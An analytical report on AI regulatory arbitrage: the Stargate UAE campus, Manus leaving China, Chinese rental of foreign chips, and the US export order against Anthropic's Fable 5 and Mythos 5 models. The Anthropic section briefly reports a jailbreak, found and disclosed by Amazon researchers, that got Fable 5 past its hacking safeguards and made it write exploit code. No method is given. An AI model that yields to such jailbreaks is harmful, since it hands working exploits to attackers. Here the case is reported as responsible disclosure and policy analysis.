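The project is probably slightly behind schedule. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on Track for 2026 Launch* gave the third quarter of 2026 as the target for the first 200 megawatts. By mid-November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a paid press release, described this capacity only as "supposed to be live this year". There is no public confirmation that it was running by early December.

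OpenAI's models already run in the United Arab Emirates outside the new Stargate site. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that Abu Dhabi's food-safety authority is piloting them to check import applications against its regulations, using chips in Emirati data centres. The country had many data centres before Stargate, so the pilot doesn't show that the new site has opened.

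The first phase would give OpenAI about a seventh as much compute as it used worldwide in December 2025, and the whole cluster would provide more than that worldwide total. The first phase needs about 100,000 GB300 chips. Under the reported quota of 100,000 a year, supplying the rest of the cluster would have taken another seven years, far too long to finish by 2028. That date is now possible because newer chips are more powerful and the July rule removed the need for a licence, but it also depends on the construction of eight more buildings going well.

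### The Iran war

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Iran also threatened Stargate UAE by name. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site, whose location was not public at the time. Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed and which Iran attacked during the war.

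Emirati officials have since been rethinking the campus. Four of Reuters' six anonymous sources expected a network of data centres across the country instead of one 5-gigawatt site. Builders would finish the first phase roughly as planned, with added protection. For later phases, officials were considering underground halls, air defences and, for military and other sensitive data, facilities inside mountains in the north. Reuters couldn't establish how close they were to a decision or what the changes would cost. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's specifics.

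Dispersing the chips would affect training more than serving customers, because a chatbot can run from many medium-sized sites but a large training run is easier when the chips are close together. The plan would therefore make Abu Dhabi less useful to a developer that wanted to move its biggest training runs there.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia is trying something similar through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. A gigawatt at Stargate UAE would cost about fifteen times that sum, so Humain has yet to raise most of the money it needs. The company says it is on schedule despite the war.

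Humain has had less help from the US government. The July 2026 rule moved only the Emirates into the favoured group of countries, so Humain still needs licences. In November 2025 it received a licence of the same size as G42's, and xAI announced that it would develop a 500-megawatt site with Humain in Saudi Arabia.

### Why build in Abu Dhabi

Electricity makes up only about 7% of a large AI site's yearly cost, so cheap power, the usual explanation for building in the Gulf, is probably not the main reason. Abu Dhabi also has no large surplus of power. IT Business Net, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the electricity use of all Emirati data centres in 2025 at about 3 terawatt-hours, out of national demand of 173. At full load, the Stargate cluster alone would use about 10 terawatt-hours a year, and the 5-gigawatt campus almost 52. The utilities will have to build much of that supply.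 They may do so faster than American utilities, and a developer short of compute would value early power more than cheap power.

In the Carnegie model described earlier, a data centre opens two months sooner in the Emirates than in the United States, before any delay from the war. At the model's cost of delay, that lead is worth roughly $90 million for a 100-megawatt site. By Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE, a site of that size costs about $3.8 billion to build, so a 2.4% chance of losing it to a missile would cancel the advantage, even before counting lost income. These figures are averages, however, and an American county can block a project altogether. That is much less likely in Abu Dhabi, where the ruling family controls both the government and the builder.

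Money is a more convincing reason. If G42 owns the chips, OpenAI can use a site that costs tens of billions of dollars without buying it. The Emirates also fund developers directly. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes.

OpenAI gains customers as well. In November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the signing of four agreements in Abu Dhabi, including a five-year deal to bring its models to Emirati businesses, schools and public bodies. OpenAI also says the site could serve everyone within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population. Being closer to those people probably brings little benefit. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*, the site will cut transmission times to Africa and India only slightly.

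There is little sign that lighter AI rules drew OpenAI to the UAE. Emirati AI rules are light, but OpenAI had few American rules to escape in May 2025. Congress had passed no frontier-AI law, and California's governor did not sign SB 53 until four months later. OpenAI was also expanding in the United States. In the week it announced Stargate UAE, a developer secured $11.6 billion to enlarge a data centre planned for OpenAI in Texas.

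OpenAI would almost certainly have gone to Abu Dhabi even if AI rules were identical everywhere, given the money and customers on offer. The deal is therefore better described as foreign investment than as regulatory arbitrage. A developer could still use the site for arbitrage later, if American rules on training became much stricter and chips were already running in the Gulf.

### Whose law would apply

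A model trained or run in Abu Dhabi would be subject to several countries' laws. The table compares two ways OpenAI could use the site.

| Law | Model trained in Abu Dhabi and sold worldwide | Model trained in Texas and run in Abu Dhabi for Emirati customers |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati law | Covers the site, the data held there and any copying of works for training | Covers the site and the customers' data |
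| US export law | Covers the chips, and the weights if the government chooses to control them | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Applies, because it covers the developer wherever it trains | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies if OpenAI develops or operates the model partly in New York | The same |
| EU AI Act | Applies once OpenAI offers the model in the EU | Doesn't apply to this use, unless the output is meant for the EU |

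Moving a training run to Abu Dhabi would free OpenAI only from rules tied to the place of training. Emirati copyright law, for example, would replace American fair use for copies made there. The rules that most affect frontier models today would still apply, since they cover the company or its sales.

OpenAI may never train a leading model at the campus. Official descriptions emphasise services for the region, such as connecting Emirati government agencies to AI models. But the published terms do not appear to rule out training, and the finished cluster would have more compute than the largest site in Epoch AI's survey, Colossus 2, has now.

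### What the host could do

The main worry about the Gulf is the power the host government would gain. To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put the model's weights on servers there. Anyone who copied them could run the model on other chips without OpenAI's safeguards. Encryption and strict access limits would make theft harder, but the host government controls the land, the power supply and the police, and G42 would probably own the hardware. The Emirates are an absolute monarchy, so OpenAI could expect less help from courts and the press if the government made a secret demand.

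The host could also use the site as leverage without stealing anything. If OpenAI came to depend on the full cluster, Emirati officials could threaten to cut its power or delay its permits unless the company changed how its models behave or shared information about users. They would hardly need to state the threat, because OpenAI would know what it stood to lose.

Some American critics worry more about China. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) says that G42 allegedly has a history of transferring technology to China, and that the head of the export-control agency considers its enforcement understaffed. Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026) reports that officials argued over G42's earlier licences, partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department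 official told Freifeld that the new rule leaves no room for that debate. She adds that the Emirates are the only country in their new group that is outside the international export-control regimes.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has also raised a possible conflict of interest, saying that the royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to President Trump's family. The rule contains no evidence that this influenced the decision. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, had told Congress in February that the Emirates had obtained nothing they couldn't have had otherwise, because the US government wants to export AI chips. He also said that, to his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China.

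Defenders of the deal argue that Washington retains more bargaining power than the Emirates. AI chips go out of date within a few years, and the best replacements come from American companies. The Emirates also rely on American military protection, which the war has made more valuable to them. If G42 misused its chips, the Commerce Department could let its exemption lapse in April 2027 or end it sooner. The State Department tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance" in a statement reported by Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

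In Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025), Amos Hochstein, a former American envoy, warns that allies who can't get American technology could fall into China's sphere of influence. But China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute and uses smuggled American chips to make up for shortages at home. It could hardly supply a 5-gigawatt campus soon, so the United States has room to insist on strict terms.

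The American threat to withhold future chips should discourage the host from seizing the site or openly blackmailing its tenants. It protects less well against the theft of weights, which could go unnoticed and which no later penalty could undo. The monitoring system is supposed to show who is using the clusters, but a thief could run the copied weights elsewhere.

The control also depends on an administration willing to use it. Under the licence system, officials had to approve each large purchase. Now an approved buyer can import chips unless officials step in, and the buyers include the Emirati armed forces. The Commerce Department must decide before April 2027 whether G42 has become American enough to stay on the list. By then, OpenAI may already be running its models on G42's chips.

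## Chinese developers that moved abroad

Chinese AI companies have gone abroad largely because of the law, whereas OpenAI went to Abu Dhabi mainly for money and customers. The Chinese companies are therefore the best evidence that regulatory arbitrage happens in this industry. A few start-ups have moved their headquarters and staff out of China, while the biggest developers have kept both at home and rented advanced chips in other countries.

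### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet, write reports and carry out other tasks by itself. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). When Manus launched in March 2025, Chinese state media celebrated it as the country's next DeepSeek, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Two months later, Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect.

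Butterfly Effect then closed its Chinese offices and moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore. That July, the Chinese press reported that about 40 of the company's roughly 120 employees in China were moving. Most of the others lost their jobs. The parent company also re-incorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

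At the end of 2025, after Manus had moved abroad, its annual recurring revenue was $100 million and growing by 20% a month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. That December, Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion and began building its technology into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

### Why a company changes nationality

Access to American investment was probably the most pressing reason to move. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have banned some American investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI and required investors to report others. A company counts as Chinese if it has its headquarters or legal seat in China, or if Chinese citizens and companies own at least half of it. Moving to Singapore therefore frees a company from these rules only if its Chinese founders and investors hold less than half of it.

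Access to models mattered too. Manus ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing customers outside China that were majority-owned by Chinese companies. Chips mattered less to Manus because it trained no frontier model, but the American licence rule for buyers with Chinese parent companies could give other start-ups a further reason to move.

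Some customers also distrust Chinese AI. Australia and Taiwan, for example, banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. It is unclear how much business Manus lost because of this distrust, but Meta evidently saw Chinese ownership as a problem. When Meta announced its purchase of Manus, it promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

HeyGen, a video-generation company founded in Shenzhen, moved to Los Angeles before Manus left China. Benchmark invested in both companies. These moves look much more like regulatory arbitrage than Stargate UAE does. Manus kept its product and core team when it moved, and it would have had little reason to leave if American law and suppliers had treated Chinese and Singaporean companies alike.

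### China cancels the sale

China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), opened a security review of Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026. In March the authorities barred two Manus co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the NDRC issued a one-sentence order to cancel the deal and gave no reasons. China had never before used its 2021 rules on foreign investment to undo a completed purchase.

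Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). In August Manus told some users to back up their work before it deleted the data they had created since the purchase. By early September the founders were again running an independent company. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that the company's ownership was still unsettled and that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, was a possible main shareholder.

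China had practical means of enforcing its order against an American buyer and a Singaporean company. Two of the founders were in China and couldn't leave. Meta earned about $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024, so defying the order could have been expensive. O'Melveny also notes that the NDRC referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a company, apparently to cover the business that had developed in China despite its legal seat in Singapore.

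The order undid the sale, but Manus is still based in Singapore. However, if Tencent and other Chinese investors ended up with more than half of the company, Manus would have the same trouble with American investors and model suppliers that it left China to avoid.

### What companies and staff may take out of China

Chinese officials can use several laws to restrict an AI company's move abroad, depending on what the company wants to take with it, though no single law forbids it to leave. China's list of restricted technologies has included some recommendation algorithms and AI language tools since 2020, and a company needs a licence to export them. Separate rules limit the transfer of data abroad.

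According to O'Melveny, the authorities considered both sets of rules in the Manus case, but neither would have let them reverse a sale. Competition law might have, but only after a long review with published reasons. The foreign-investment rules were quicker. They cover direct and indirect foreign investment in important technology, and the NDRC can review a deal that nobody reported to it, attach conditions to it or ban it. In April 2026 the agency announced that it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI companies much more closely.

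The limits on people are harder to determine. The travel ban on the two founders is the clearest case. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. There appears to be no published rule that generally bars AI staff from taking jobs abroad, and a ban on one project's founders does little to stop a little-known engineer from doing so.

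According to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China". That is probably true of companies that have already built something valuable there, but the order also gives founders who want foreign money a reason to leave earlier, before they have a product for the NDRC to claim.

### Renting chips in other countries

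Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, could hardly move as Manus did. They have tens of thousands of employees, and most of their business is in China. They mainly lack advanced chips, which they can rent abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, according to TechSpot, citing the *Financial Times*. The newspaper's sources described a steady shift abroad since April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

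The Carnegie Endowment reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Nvidia may not sell to Chinese customers. Chinese companies have reserved much of South-East Asia's new compute under contracts of five to seven years.

These deals were legal because American export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology. When Tencent rents a server in Japan, the chips stay there, while engineers in Shenzhen send their code over the internet and get a trained model back. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power in this way wasn't an export, and repeated this in 2014, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. If Tencent had wanted to buy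 the same chips for its own data centre in Japan, the seller would have needed a licence.

### How much compute China rents

Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter's attempt to count the country's supply from every source, gives these estimates:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
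|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, renting gives Chinese companies 56% more compute than they have at home and supplies more than twice as much as smuggling. The rental estimate is also the least certain part of the count, because ChinaTalk simulated it from reports about individual clusters, including a very large one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for unreported sites.

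King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals. The upper figure is roughly all the compute that cloud companies had available to rent to anyone, so China is unlikely to be renting nearly that much. King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000.

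Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained models on this compute, so ChinaTalk seems wrong to suspect that transmission delays prevent Chinese developers from using much of it for large training runs. More serious obstacles are that the rented chips are in many separate places and that Chinese law limits the data a developer can send abroad.

### The American response

The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department control remote access to AI chips, wherever the chips are. It was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. A milder bill from June would let cloud companies report suspicious customers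 voluntarily.

The Commerce Department then used its existing powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the site will supply significant compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. "Significant" means more than the equivalent of about 760 H100 chips, and Tencent's deal in Japan is about 50 times that size. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies.

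The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the department thinks buyers there are especially likely to pass chips on. Epoch AI had found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so a data-centre operator in Singapore now has the same reason as G42 to acquire an American parent. The licence requirement also means that a Chinese start-up that needs its own chips gains less by becoming a Singaporean company.

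The rule leaves some gaps. It controls shipments and transfers of chips outside the United States, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents servers in Virginia, though the House bill would. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social-media users see. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest, and an official would find it hard to tell from outside whether a rented cluster was ranking videos or training a language model. Lawyers may also dispute whether earlier rentals were legal, because the department makes claims about this that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

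The first effects came quickly. Nvidia told partners in South-East Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that four loans worth $7.8 billion face delays, extra checks or missing lenders, though nobody has reported a cancelled deal. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to four people cited in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Chinese suppliers can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest of them, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

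### What made the moves possible

Manus could leave China within months because it had so little to move. It had a small core team, owned no large data centres, and sold a service that customers could use from anywhere. A frontier developer has thousands of employees and needs about a million H100-equivalents. The companies that rented chips are much bigger than Manus, but they moved only their training runs, to data centres that others had already paid for.

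Both kinds of move also needed a country willing to host them. Singapore accepted Manus's headquarters, and Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. But Malaysia's data centres rely on American chips, so it can't host Chinese customers for long if the United States objects. Two days after the Commerce Department released its rule, the Malaysian government said data centres must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

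China has shown little sign of objecting to the rentals, perhaps because the companies, their researchers and the finished models stay under its control. It did intervene when a team and its technology passed to an American owner, and took four months to do so. The US government took far longer to act on renting, which its officials had declared legal in 2009. By the time it acted, Alibaba and ByteDance had spent more than a year and a half training models on chips they could not have imported, and they will keep those models even if the rentals end.

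## Could an American laboratory leave the United States?

China took four months to undo the sale of Manus, but the US government has never had to stop a frontier developer from leaving, because none has tried. In 2026 Anthropic had more reason to leave than any American laboratory before it. It had a dispute with the Pentagon in February, and in June the Commerce Department's export controls led it to switch off its two best models. European politicians twice proposed that it move. Anthropic has given no public sign of wanting to, but the June export controls show how the US government could stop a laboratory that wanted to leave.

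### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's contracts with the American military ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them "for any lawful purpose", and in late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company drop both restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which bars defence contractors from using its models in government work.

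Anthropic sued, and courts have reached different conclusions. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

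The first European invitation came within weeks of the dispute, when Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesman for Germany's Social Democrats, wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. DW's *AI: Could Germany adopt Anthropic?* (2026) describes his plan to offer Anthropic a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, new European investors such as pension funds, and a guaranteed partnership with European governments. Mieves admitted that the plan probably wouldn't work. Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, pointed out that Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's main investors and that the company depends on American cloud services. He thought a move could endanger its contracts and funding, and preferred a joint laboratory in Europe.

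In *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht also rejected the idea of simply moving Anthropic to Europe. He argued that other democracies could still offer worried developers better conditions, giving them a hedge against their own government.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

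Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said the demand came without warning and the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to do either.

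The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objects that this order did not follow a transparent or fair process.

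The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify them too. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but the government later accepted a fairly narrow fix, which fits Anthropic's account better than Sacks's.

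### The legal basis

Bloomberg published the order four days later. It was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without consulting the public, and it had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

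Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two kinds of transaction in the letter: sending or taking the models out of the United States, and releasing them to a foreign national. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

The government had a stronger legal case for controlling model weights than for controlling remote access to a model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive the weights; they send questions over the internet and get answers back. Export officials had long left cloud computing outside their rules, and in 2016 they wrote that "potential access" to technology was not a release of it.

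The government could reply that access still gives away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a method known as distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to sharing a program's object code, the version a computer runs. Export rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner as a deemed export, although an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in listed countries such as Russia and China, which is an odd basis for denying access to civilian users such as a British hospital.

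Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that using a model online isn't an export. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the question remains open. A ruling in the company's favour would do little to help a laboratory leave. Even if foreigners could legally use Fable 5 online, the government could still forbid Anthropic to send the model's weights to a data centre in Munich.

### How the order ended

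Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed export licences. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what changed. The company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. OpenAI received no such order, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

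### Austria's letter

While Fable 5 was still switched off, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Henna Virkkunen at the European Commission. He asked the EU to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", and offered legal certainty, market access and capital. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* notes that he didn't explain how this could happen. He might have meant anything from a European subsidiary to a new headquarters.

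Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters, and Virkkunen's office had not publicly responded by the next day, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). Neither appears to have taken up the proposal since. On 1 July the Commission said it would "intensify" its talks with Anthropic, but MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that these concerned access to Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency. Two weeks later a member of Anthropic's technical staff told a European Parliament committee that the company would keep cooperating with the American government, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

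Europe would have struggled to host Anthropic anyway. At the end of 2025, the whole EU probably had less AI compute than the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents the company was using. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the proposal unrealistic for political reasons too, because the Trump administration would probably retaliate and the company is strongly patriotic.

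### Redwood's argument

A laboratory would have to take its chips, staff, money and model weights abroad together to escape US government control. Redwood Research argues that it couldn't do this secretly. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know. Smugglers typically move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would have to move millions, most of them in large data centres that officials could easily watch.

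Once the government knew of the move, it could use export law to stop the chips from leaving. The president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block the transfer of money. In Redwood's view, the act could also block the transfer of the weights, since a company could hardly settle abroad without dealing with foreigners. Breaking either set of rules is a crime. Cloud companies, banks and shipping firms that helped would also face penalties, so the laboratory would have to organise the move almost alone.

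The founders might instead abandon everything in the United States and start again elsewhere. Redwood thinks they would lose their competitive position unless they were already far ahead. They would need new chips, but the US government could threaten to cut off American equipment and software to any manufacturer that supplied them. Major international banks would refuse their business for fear of losing access to the American market, so even paying salaries would be difficult. If they secretly took the weights, a very capable model would appear without the long training run it should have needed, which would give them away.

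Redwood expects the government to use these powers, because officials of both parties see leadership in AI as a matter of national security and a departure would dominate the news for weeks. It doesn't expect the government to make an exception for a move to an allied country. The United States has already threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China, and used sanctions to make European companies obey its policy on Iran.

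Blocking a departure would also be legally easier than nationalising the company. The president generally needs Congress's consent to seize private property, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that allowed seizures have expired.

### Chip sales and slow growth abroad

One objection is that the same government has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China and approved huge data centres in the Gulf. Redwood replies that chip sales earn money for American companies and make other countries dependent on them, while a departing laboratory would take its profits with it. Officials can also stop the chip sales later, but they can't easily make a company come back.

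The June order supports this distinction. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, mocked the administration for wanting to sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britons away from America's best models. The policy may look inconsistent, but it shows that a government can be lenient about chips and strict about frontier models. The fact that the order didn't last long is weaker evidence for the opposite view, because Washington had reason to fear that a long ban would shake confidence in American AI, and a laboratory's departure would do the same.

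Slow growth abroad is a harder problem for Redwood. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, builds every new data centre in Canada and Finland for five years and lets its American sites age. Each project looks like an ordinary investment. By the time Larkfield announces that it is moving its headquarters to Toronto, most of its chips and many of its researchers are already abroad. A model trained in Finland would not have to be exported from the United States, although the government might still claim control over it because it was made with American technology.

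Redwood also predicts a backlash against gradual moves, citing the abandoned diffusion rule. A future administration could revive the rule's limits on compute abroad. It could also stop Larkfield from buying replacement chips, leaving the company with ageing hardware within a few years. But to prevent the move, officials would have to notice a slow trend and act against investments they might welcome individually. Redwood's conclusion is convincing for a sudden departure but much less certain for one that takes a decade.

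### Researchers who leave on their own

Redwood concedes that export and sanctions laws probably can't stop individual researchers from emigrating with their own savings. It assumes that the knowledge in their heads wouldn't be enough to compete with the laboratory they left, so its argument doesn't require the United States to bar them from leaving, as China barred two of Manus's founders.

Mistral is a test of that assumption. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the company in Paris in 2023, and no government stopped them. Its models still lag behind the best American ones, and in June 2026 it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $23.2 billion, about a fortieth of Anthropic's $965 billion. Experienced people can build a serious company in Europe, but they have not yet built a frontier developer there.

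Controls on models could drive researchers away. The June order kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models, and Rozenshtein warns that such rules could exclude the people needed to fix a safety problem. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that many Chinese-born researchers would go home. There is no evidence that this happened in the 18 days the order lasted. A permanent version would be riskier because many leading researchers in the United States come from China.

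### Emergency powers and the courts

Redwood's essay relies heavily on the emergency powers act but largely passes over the act's limits. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points to the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials". A laboratory could argue that model weights are information, and no court has settled whether they are. The president must also identify an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, although courts have usually let presidents interpret that phrase broadly. Redwood does address the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs under the same act, arguing that it matters little because tariffs are taxes, unlike blocks on transactions.

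These limits would probably change the government's choice of law more than the outcome. The Berman Amendment doesn't apply to the export regulations, so officials could use those regulations for weights and chips and the emergency powers for bank transfers. Chips and bank transfers aren't informational materials, so the amendment wouldn't protect them anyway. The government's case is weakest on weights for now, because the Trump administration rescinded the diffusion rule, which would have put them on the list of controlled technology. The government could quickly fill that gap with a new "is informed" letter.

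A court might still strike the letter down. The June order shows that officials in a hurry can draft such a letter badly, and the California ruling shows that judges sometimes rule against the government even when it claims a threat to national security. But that ruling came almost six months after the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic could wait because most of its customers were outside the government. A company whose bank accounts the president had frozen might not survive that long unless a judge suspended the freeze within days. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, even though it thought the order was wrong.

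### A weak bargaining chip

California has little control over what it would cost a company to leave the state, but the federal government can raise the cost of moving abroad, as export controls did in the Larkfield calculation. Redwood concludes that AI companies will be unable to use the threat of relocation to bargain against federal regulation.

Anthropic's conduct in June fits that conclusion. It sent senior technical staff to Washington, improved its filter and offered the government more access to its work. It did not publicly threaten to leave, although Europeans were inviting it to move and it had an unusually strong grievance.

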